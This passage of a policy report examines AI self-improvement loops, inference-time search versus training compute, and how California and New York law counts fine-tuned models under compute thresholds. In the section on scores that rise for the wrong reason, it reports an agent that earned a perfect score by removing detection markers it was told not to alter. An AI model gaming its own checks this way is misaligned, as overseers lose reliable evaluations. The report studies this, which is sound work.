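AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a similar loop to improve programs other than its own scaffold. In the version described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies a first program and an evaluator that scores it. Language models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores each variant and keeps the best correct ones for the next round. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that all of this happens at inference time. That work builds on OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation, so someone with Model M can run the loop without Google's software.

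AlphaEvolve's best-known results concern matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computation. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the system matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. For two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a method with 48 multiplications instead of 49. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026) used the system to rewrite an optimisation program that takes about five hours per run on one GPU. The rewritten program gave a better bound on how fast the work must grow as matrices get larger.

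Such results become self-improvement when the program is used to train Gemini, the model family that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up a matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut the training time by 1 per cent.

A compute threshold would not capture this small gain, because a faster routine carries out the same operations in less time. The next model has the same FLOP count but costs less to train. A 1 per cent saving on a run of 10^26 operations, at the earlier estimate of $70 million, is $700,000. The FLOP count rises only if the developer spends the saving on more training.

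### Whether the gains carry over

A loop that selects for one benchmark may produce a scaffold that suits only that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving their best SWE-bench scaffold to two other models. The score of o3-mini rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. With the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than the older Claude, so on these tasks a better scaffold raised scores much more than a newer model did.

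The Polyglot scaffold helped other models far less. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8, a gain of about three exercises out of 225 each. Zhang and colleagues count this as transfer too, but gains of this size could easily be noise.

Liu and colleagues found clearer transfer. The scaffold that Qwen had evolved on SWE-bench raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 50.0 to 66.7 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0 to 75.0 per cent on the same tasks. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised Qwen's own scores from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and from 41.7 to 55.0 per cent on a multilingual one. The Huxley-Gödel scaffold from the same starting point lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and gained 1.6 on the multilingual benchmark. Good transfer therefore seems to depend on the loop that evolves the scaffold.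 Where transfer works, someone could evolve a scaffold on a cheap model and publish the code for use with a stronger one, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection, that earlier studies had not checked whether the same effort would achieve more if the agent simply tried each task several times. They compared scaffold rewriting with repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using three closed models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method had a budget of five rounds or attempts. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved with and without access to the benchmark's own tests for feedback and selection.

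| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts, one chosen | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Scaffold rewritten over five rounds | 67.4 | 69.7 |

The figure of 82.0 overstates how well repeated attempts would work in practice, because the tests pick out the correct answer and a user with a new problem rarely has such tests. But repeated attempts outperform scaffold evolution even without them. A better scaffold could still be worth evolving if it helped with later tasks, so Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose among them, and tested the chosen scaffolds on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after evolution.

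This result weakens Liu and colleagues' case without refuting it, since they made no comparison with repeated attempts and some of their gain may come from retries. The starting points also differed. Wang and colleagues' models already solved about 70 per cent of the tasks with only a command line, and their remaining failures may be due to the models themselves. Qwen began at 51 per cent on Polyglot and had more to gain from better tools.

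Wang and colleagues themselves found large gains on unfamiliar tasks. They tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the agent could rewrite its whole scaffold while playing, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for jobs such as comparing successive frames of a game. Because they adapted the scaffold to one game at a time, these scores are evidence of fast adaptation but don't show whether the resulting scaffolds would help elsewhere.

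### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also used their loop to try to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up the results of commands it had never run, which it sometimes did. The scaffold attached markers to every genuine tool call, and the scoring code looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they showed that the model had made the call up. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, which it had been told not to change. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. The agents could not see the scoring functions, and cheating was more common when they could.

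In the main SWE-bench experiment, the prompt that asked o1 for an improvement included the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so answers could have leaked into the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no memorised solutions. The improved agent's transfer to Polyglot, where it scored 28.9 per cent against the first agent's 14.2, is also evidence against leakage. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which uses GPT-5.5, has stricter rules. The agent may edit its own improvement loop, but it never sees the validation results, and in the software-engineering experiments it cannot change the scoring code.

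Small samples are another problem. With 60 tasks and a score of 68 per cent, the standard error is about six points. Liu and colleagues' ten-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to six tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's five-point gain amounts to three. Since both loops choose the best of many agents on those same tasks, luck may explain a good part of these gains, though it can't plausibly explain the 42-point gain on Polyglot.

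### The ceiling set by the base model

Zhang and colleagues accept that their system is limited by the model inside it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, turn this into a short argument. Suppose a quality score V starts at V₀, cannot exceed B, and rises by η_t in round t. Then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀,

so the gains must shrink towards zero. They assume that for any fixed weights W there is a value V*(W) that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. With B = V*(W), scaffold rewriting must level off eventually, and only a change to the model itself can raise the limit.

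Progress toward that limit may be uneven. An agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to check solutions it couldn't check before. A new tool like this can produce a burst of gains while the weights stay frozen. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They have not run the decisive experiment, which would hold the model fixed and add parts of the scaffold one at a time. Their argument also doesn't include a way to calculate V*(W), so the limit for Model M might be close to what its developer measured with a plain scaffold, or far above it.

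There is some direct evidence that the base model matters. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from the Claude family, with different prompts and feedback, on 55 GitHub problems. Some problems were too hard for all 30 agents, and most of the agents failed on 23 of the 55. Running more similar agents will not solve a problem that none of them can solve. Wang and colleagues tested two models on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, using an existing scaffold called VISTA. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 25.9. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on the same games with Claude Opus 5.

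The base model also limits the quality of the rewriting. Liu and colleagues warn that their comparisons help only if the model can work out from a log why an attempt failed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which designing its own improvement process, rather than using fixed procedures, improved a frontier model's results but worsened a medium-strength model's. By August 2026, though, Qwen could manage the rewriting with about three billion active parameters, so Model M's size alone probably doesn't rule it out.

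### When the loop reaches the weights

Some systems from 2026 go beyond scaffold rewriting and change the model's weights. *SIA* (2026) combines scaffold edits with weight updates that are training in the usual sense. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. An open model with 27 billion parameters receives its own weights and its graded answers, works out why it fails, and edits the weights directly. It tests the edits on practice problems and keeps those that help. Its accuracy rose over eight consecutive sessions, while smaller models in one family either made no edits or damaged themselves.

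The method uses only the forward passes of ordinary inference and no gradients, so a rule that equates training with gradient updates would count none of its compute. A rule that counts every operation spent on computing the weights would include the forward passes, but the total would still be small. For Model M, processing a billion tokens this way would take 8 × 10^19 FLOP, a third of the compute in one of the fine-tuning rounds.

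## What inference-time search adds and how it trades against training

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, repeated attempts at a task did better than a rewritten scaffold, and they need no new code. Repeated attempts are the simplest kind of inference-time search. Like scaffold rewriting, this search adds nothing to Model M's training compute. How much this matters depends on how far search can replace a bigger training run.

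### The main kinds of search

Researchers often call inference-time search "test-time scaling". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists its forms as multiple samples, longer deliberation, search over partial solutions, verification and reranking.

A model using longer reasoning writes out intermediate steps, looks for mistakes and may change its approach before it answers. OpenAI's first model trained to work this way was o1, released in late 2024. Each extra token Model M generates takes 8 × 10^10 FLOP.

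In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same task several times from scratch, and a checker picks one of the answers. Each attempt can be a whole agent session with tools and many steps, so running many agents in parallel on the same task is often repeated sampling on a larger scale. Agents can also split a task into parts.

In tree search, software asks the model for several possible next steps in an unfinished answer, estimates how promising each one is and extends the best. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows how much this can improve a model without changing its weights. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the program's trained network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it on the Elo scale of playing strength, where the best humans are in the low 3,000s.

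### What more attempts buy

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose Model M solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average. Ten attempts give it a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one correct answer, a hundred give 63 per cent, and five hundred give 99.3 per cent.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that using a benchmark's average success rate in it gives too high a result. If a model solves one problem 2 per cent of the time and never solves another, the average is 1 per cent, and the formula predicts 63 per cent success after a hundred attempts. The true figure is 43 per cent, because more attempts don't help with the second problem.

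Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the effect on real tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9 per cent of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per problem, at least one attempt passed the tests on 56 per cent of the problems, compared with 43 per cent for the best single-attempt system at the time. With only five attempts, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 per cent for $10.80 in total, beating two stronger closed models in the same scaffold: GPT-4o solved 24.0 per cent for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7 per cent for $51. All these models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because they date from the same period.

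The eight Pythia models, which were trained on little code, solved none of the problems in a programming-contest set even with 10,000 attempts.

### Why the checker matters

Generating more answers is useful only if there is a way to identify a correct one. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of mathematics word problems and raised the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But when a majority vote or a scoring model chose the answer, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

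A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers sets a limit of its own. Let q be the chance that an attempt is wrong and passes anyway. If the software keeps sampling until something passes, and the checker accepts every correct answer, the accepted answer is correct with probability

p / (p + q).

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. In the earlier example, p is 0.01. If the checker passes one wrong answer in fifty, q is about 0.02, and the accepted answer is correct only a third of the time. More compute makes the model more likely to find an answer that passes, but that answer is no more likely to be correct.

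Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to find which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. Several of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling. When the researchers also penalized each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

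The same problem appears in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) finds that automatic scoring accepts solutions that people reject. It also finds that more samples do not close the gap between automatic scoring and human judgment, and that the gap widens on harder problems. A proof checker avoids this because it accepts only valid proofs, but few tasks have such a checker.

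### The exchange rate

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimate how much training compute extra inference compute can replace at the same performance. For most language tasks, they expect one to two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more inference compute to save about one order of magnitude of training compute. If a task requires step-by-step reasoning or can be split into easier parts, they expect two to three orders more inference to save about two orders of training. If a computer can easily check answers and failed attempts have few consequences, they expect five to six orders to save three to four.

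Pistillo and Villalobos reused the second and third of these estimates when they examined legal loopholes. They write that two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute can usually replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance levels off. In mathematics and coding, five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace three to four of training compute.

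The evidence for the larger figures is thin. Villalobos and Atkinson worked from published results for AlphaCode, a programming system, and Minerva, a mathematics model, and from their own tests of small programs that play the board game Hex. To reach six orders of magnitude, they extended their fitted curve to twice the range of the data, and they say they have low confidence in the result. The label "mathematics" is also too broad, because they had seen the large trade only in programming and formal proofs, while Minerva's gains on ordinary mathematics problems levelled off. Pistillo and Villalobos add data from Brown and colleagues, in which a thousandfold increase in inference compute on a coding benchmark was equivalent to somewhat more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. These data support trading three orders of magnitude of inference for two of training, but they don't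 cover a trade of six for four.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) combined public benchmark runs with estimates of each model's training compute to compare how many tokens different models needed for the same score. To reach 70 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 used 111,300. He estimates that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which he considers consistent with the 2023 estimate.

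The two studies agree less closely than they seem to. Their token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, but each token takes more computation on a larger model. If the larger models had about three times as many parameters, the smaller ones used only about five times as many operations. The studies also measured different things. The 2023 report had too little data to quantify the effect of longer reasoning, while Ruiloba Portilla's data consist of single runs and leave out repeated sampling. His result is evidence about reasoning models, and the claim of five or six orders of magnitude for checkable tasks still depends on the older work.

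Training compute may not determine how much a model gains from search. Roberts and colleagues fitted curves to 106 small models and found that a developer who expects many attempts per question should train a smaller model on far more data than usual. The smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so the same inference budget allows more attempts. Model M is already built this way, with 375 training tokens per parameter compared with a common rule of thumb of 20. None of their test models had more than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a model with 40 billion.

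### Model M on one hard task

A model at the old US threshold of 10^26 FLOP used about 28 times Model M's training compute, or 1.44 orders of magnitude more. A model at the European threshold used 2.8 times Model M's training compute. The table converts these gaps into extra inference, assuming each exchange rate holds evenly across its range.

| Estimate | Kind of task | Orders of inference for orders of training | To match 10^25 | To match 10^26 |
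|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks | 1–2 for about 1 | 3–8 times | Out of range |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | General | 2–3 for about 2 | 3–5 times | 28–150 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Mathematics and coding | 5–6 for 3–4 | About 5 times | 150–250 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Graduate science | 1.4 for 1 | 4 times | 105 times |

A checker that takes little compute to run extends the range over which inference compute can replace training compute, but it does not improve the rate at which one substitutes for the other. On most language tasks, where search replaces only about one order of magnitude of training compute, Model M could match a model trained with at most 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the European threshold.

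A hundredfold increase in Model M's compute per answer is a reasonable middle estimate for matching the 10^26 model. A thousandfold increase is a cautious estimate, because Villalobos and Atkinson measure the increase relative to the larger model's compute per answer, which is several times Model M's.

Suppose an agent running on Model M processes a million tokens per attempt at a hard programming task. Each attempt takes 8 × 10^16 FLOP, ignoring the extra compute needed for long texts. A hundred attempts take 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or one part in 450,000 of Model M's training compute. If the chips generate text at a tenth of their peak speed, this takes 22 GPU-hours and costs $40 at the earlier price. The attempts can run in parallel, so eight chips would finish in under three hours. A thousand attempts would cost $400, compared with about $70 million to train the larger model.

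The saving disappears with heavy use. At $40 a task, 1.75 million tasks would cost as much as training the 10^26 model, so a company with millions of users may do better to train it. Someone who wants very good answers to a few questions may do better to use inference-time search.

Prices may also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops quickly, and Ruiloba Portilla puts the median drop for one set of benchmarks at 73-fold a year. But much of that drop comes from newer models, so someone who keeps using Model M gets only part of it.

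### Tasks on which search fails

Spending the $40 doesn't help if Model M lacks a fact it needs. Villalobos and Atkinson exclude tasks that depend on specific knowledge or on a very particular skill, such as rhyming. Search also fails when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, or when testing an answer is slow, expensive or dangerous. Repeated sampling suits a program that can be tested in seconds, but not a laboratory procedure that uses up materials and time on each attempt. They name hacking and chip design as important tasks where answers might be easy to check, and hacking is one of the dangers that compute thresholds are supposed to catch.

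AI research falls in between. A model can propose a thousand changes to its training method with little compute, but testing each one may take hours of GPU time. Villalobos and Atkinson analysed a comparable case in the published results for AlphaCode, which generates many programs but may submit only ten. They found that 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute replaced about one order of magnitude of training compute, and that further samples eventually stopped helping. This suggests that search could make Model M a somewhat better researcher in its own improvement loop, perhaps comparable to a model with ten times its training compute. A much larger effect would need a test that uses little compute and reliably predicts whether a change will work.

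### Ord's argument

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a rule of thumb that one order of magnitude more inference is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with about 10^27. A legal threshold between those two figures would exempt the first model and cover the second, although they would be equally capable on the task given the extra inference. By the same rule, Model M would need about 115 times more inference to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

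Ord's own example is extreme. On the 2023 figures, training compute can be cut by three orders of magnitude only where answers are easy to check. He accepts that present methods often reach a plateau that no amount of compute can pass. But his argument doesn't depend on the increase applying everywhere, because a user could multiply inference by 100,000 on only a few important tasks. High running costs make open-weight models less attractive to ordinary users and to thieves who want to run them on a large scale, but someone who needs a high level of performance only a few times could get it from more of these models.

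Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, when a finished model answers a request, from inference during training, when a developer uses search to produce better training data. In the second case, the developer trains a new model to give the improved answers without searching, then applies search to the new model and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero learned this way. The fine-tuning loops described earlier are a modest version of this process, and it is unknown whether language models can improve as much through it as AlphaGo Zero did. Ord thinks the process could become a form of recursive self-improvement, though it might also stall quickly or work only in fields such as mathematics.

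A count of training compute may include one kind of inference and miss the other. Ord reads the European total as including inference during training but not inference at deployment. But the duties apply only once a company places the model on the European market, so a developer could go through several rounds internally before any outsider learned of it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, is more doubtful about the wording, and thinks regulators would have to stretch the phrase about cumulative training compute quite far to cover the sources of reasoning models' abilities.

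In a February 2025 essay, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training thresholds. By October he had softened his conclusion, writing that inference scaling complicates the approach but that governments need not abandon thresholds, because large models also benefit from search.

### Plateaus and larger models

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's worry about a jump from 10^24 to the equivalent of 10^27 during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty based on training thresholds. In every half-year period he examined, scores flattened or fell once models used more than a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget. He concludes that training compute still limits what a model can achieve with search. He thinks this slightly weakens Ord's worry, but that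 thresholds should still account for gains from search. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* likewise says that trading inference compute against training compute works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

Larger models also seem to make better use of extra inference on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times the training compute and gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test. He calculated each gain from only two settings of reasoning effort, so the exact ratios mean little. But Brown and colleagues had found a similar pattern with repeated sampling. At equal inference compute, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model found correct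 answers to more mathematics problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, while the larger model almost always did better on contest programming.

Newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores plateau. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The owner of an older model can't get these gains by letting it run longer, and would have to fine-tune it to reason for longer or build a better search around it.

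This reply is a good answer to the claim that training compute no longer matters. A threshold meant to pick out the most capable models can still do so if larger models stay ahead when everyone uses search. The reply is a weaker defense of a threshold meant to catch models that can do a particular kind of harm. If a task becomes dangerous at the level a 10^26 model reaches in one attempt, and Model M reaches that level in a hundred, it matters little that the larger model would do even better with a hundred attempts.

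## How California and New York count fine-tuned models

Since President Trump revoked the federal order, states have set the compute thresholds that bind developers in the United States. California's governor vetoed a first bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one in 2025. New York's governor signed her state's act in December 2025 and a rewritten version three months later. All four texts use 10^26 operations as the main threshold. They differ in how they treat models built from someone else's weights, mostly because of a few short definitions.

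### SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Under the final text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million would have been a "covered model". Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million would have created a new covered model, and whoever tuned it would have had all the duties of a developer.

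Developers would have calculated these costs from average cloud prices at the start of the run. At the prices used earlier, 10^26 operations cost between $70 million and $125 million, depending on how efficiently the chips run, so a model could exceed the operations threshold but cost too little to be covered. This would have become more common as chips got cheaper. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

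The fine-tuning threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. If a company downloaded a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25 of its own, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The fine-tuning clause still would not apply, because the original was not a covered model, and the bill had no rule for adding the two amounts together.

SB 1047 classed a covered model fine-tuned with less compute than the fine-tuning threshold as a "covered model derivative". The class also included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold around a covered model would therefore have been a derivative, though people dispute whether the law should regulate scaffolds at all.

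The clause on fine-tuned copies is badly drafted because it doesn't make clear which cost it refers to. It covers copies tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. If this means the cost of the tuning itself, only runs between roughly 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations qualify, and a $300 fine-tune produces neither a covered model nor a derivative. The clause makes more sense if it means the cost of the full 3 × 10^25 operations, which would be between $21 million and $38 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis of an earlier version, supports this reading. It gives the same definition without a dollar amount, so every fine-tune within the limit produced a derivative. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, described fine-tuned derivatives as those that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations,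 although the final text reads "not exceeding".

### Who answered for a derivative

The duties for derivatives fell on the developer of the original model, who had to write a safety protocol before training began. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. It also had to address "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning of any size, access to tools, the removal of safeguards and integration into other software. The developer therefore had to plan for a small fine-tune even if it did not count as a derivative.

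One clause came close to describing a self-improvement loop. It required the developer to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that a covered model or derivative could make post-training modifications, or create another covered model, in a way that might cause critical harm. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not release a model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

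The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that someone who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of compute was not a developer, and so had no duties under the bill. It adds that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies of released weights held by other people. Cloud companies had to identify customers who used enough resources to train a covered model, which is far more than a job of 167 GPU-hours uses.

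For an open-weight model, this put the burden on the original developer, which could test the model before release but could not see what happened to it afterwards. That is reasonable if the developer can predict what cheap fine-tuning will bring out. It works less well for a self-improvement loop that someone else runs two years later with better tools.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill targeted. The law he signed in September 2025 nevertheless kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the derivative class.

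### SB 53 adds the stages together

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Foundation models are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes operations from the original training run and from any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The act has no cost test and no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

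This closes one of SB 1047's gaps, at least for the original developer. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning now has a frontier model. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's note on both states, also says that training after the main run can push a model over the threshold.

The act does not mention synthetic data. There is a good case for counting the model's attempts in reinforcement learning, because generating them is part of the method. The case is weaker for a loop that generates ten answers, discards nine and fine-tunes on the tenth. Model M is far too small for this to matter, because after 1,000 rounds of a billion tokens each, its total is 3.84 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.64 × 10^24 including discarded attempts, which is less than 5 per cent of the threshold.

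Compute matters less once a model is over the threshold. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. No number of operations defines a substantial modification. Developers with revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts as one, so they largely choose the criterion themselves.

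These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This partly addresses Ord's worry that a company could run several rounds of self-improvement before any outsider learns of it. The developers' frameworks must cover the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. But the act does not require developers to test whether a model could improve itself or build a successor, which SB 1047 would have required.

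### Whose compute counts

A small group might download an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spend $1,000 fine-tuning it. The finished model took slightly more than 2 × 10^26 operations to train, but the group performed almost none of them.

The argument that the group inherits the earlier compute starts with the definition of a frontier model. That definition includes the original training run without limiting it to the developer's own work, and it refers to "a" preceding foundation model, which could be anyone's. Ignoring the earlier run would also let a company release a lightly altered copy of a frontier model without publishing anything. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, describes the threshold as cumulative across initial training and later modifications. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially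 modify frontier models to check whether New York's law, which uses the same definitions, covers them.

The opposite argument rests on the separate definition of a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If inherited compute were enough, the quoted words would be redundant, because everyone who had trained a frontier model would already qualify. Courts generally try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute with no effect. Someone who downloads weights also benefits from earlier computation but has not, in any ordinary sense, used the computing power that trained them.

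The definition of a developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the rule that adds the original run to later changes. The person could therefore be said to have "used" all the compute the rule attributes to the model. But this reading turns a condition about the person back into a condition about the model, which the extra words seem to prevent.

The legislative record also supports counting only the person's own compute. The legislature declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risk in the future and that this might require further legislation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing that September, describes a frontier developer as someone who "has access to the level of compute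 required to meet that threshold". This paraphrase is loose, since someone can have access to compute without using it, but it still concerns the person's resources rather than the model's history.

Lawyers have not settled the question. Gluck concludes that neither state's law is aimed at small developers, which fits poorly with counting the original model's compute toward the total of a small developer who fine-tunes it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) tells companies to ask whether their own current training exceeds, or is meant to exceed, the threshold. The firm adds that companies are not frontier developers if they only host other companies' models or build applications on them. It does not specifically address someone who downloads a frontier model and changes its weights.

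The act is probably best read as using "frontier model" to classify models and "frontier developer" to identify who owes duties. On that reading, the $1,000 copy is a frontier model, but nobody has to publish a transparency report on it, because the group that made it is not a frontier developer and the original developer's reporting duties concern its own frontier models. However, the act defines "deploy" as making a model available for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A large developer that publishes weights should therefore consider what others may do with them when it assesses the risk of release, although the act prescribes no test for this.

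If the small group did inherit the compute, it would have only a few duties. Its report would have to give little more than a website, a contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and restrictions. The group would also have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to Gluck, the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so the group would not face them for ignoring these duties.

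The question matters more for a rich company that builds on someone else's open-weight model. Suppose a firm with $2 billion in revenue downloads the 2 × 10^26-operation model and fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations. If the original model's training compute counts toward the firm's total, the firm is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework and risk assessments, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If only its own compute counts, it has none of these duties for that model.

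The definition of a frontier developer also covers a person who intends to reach the threshold. This suits a planned training run with a fixed compute budget but is harder to apply to a self-improvement loop. Someone who lets a loop run until it stops helping may have no total in mind, and would become a frontier developer only when the operations reached the threshold.

### The revenue test and the yearly review

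SB 53 places its heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version set the threshold at $100 million. The Assembly committee lists the increase among several late changes that narrowed the bill. Others removed independent audits and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

Revenue is a sensible measure of who can afford a compliance department, but it has little to do with what a person can make from downloaded weights. Under this test, a small group is not a large frontier developer unless it earns a great deal of money, no matter how capable its model becomes.

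The California legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, so it required the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether people can tell before training that the law applies to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can only recommend changes, and late amendments removed the attorney general's power to change the law's scope by regulation, so any new definition needs a new act.

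It is uncertain whether the review would bring modified models into the law. The committee thought the compute needed for a dangerous model might fall, and wrote that the department could propose criteria based on capabilities. But the statute directs the department towards models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and developers at the frontier. If the largest training runs keep growing, that would suggest a higher threshold, which would leave Model M even further below it.

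### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act began with a wider definition of a frontier model. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), includes any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also includes any model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

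Distillation exposes a weakness in any count of training operations. A student model can acquire much of a teacher's ability without a training run of the teacher's size, and the student's own FLOP count doesn't reflect the teacher's contribution. New York's clause was written to address this by taking into account where the training data came from.

Its definition of distillation was narrow, though. It covered supervised learning that uses a larger model, or a larger model's output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Four cases fall outside:

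- reinforcement learning in which a larger model scores the student's attempts, because this is not supervised learning;
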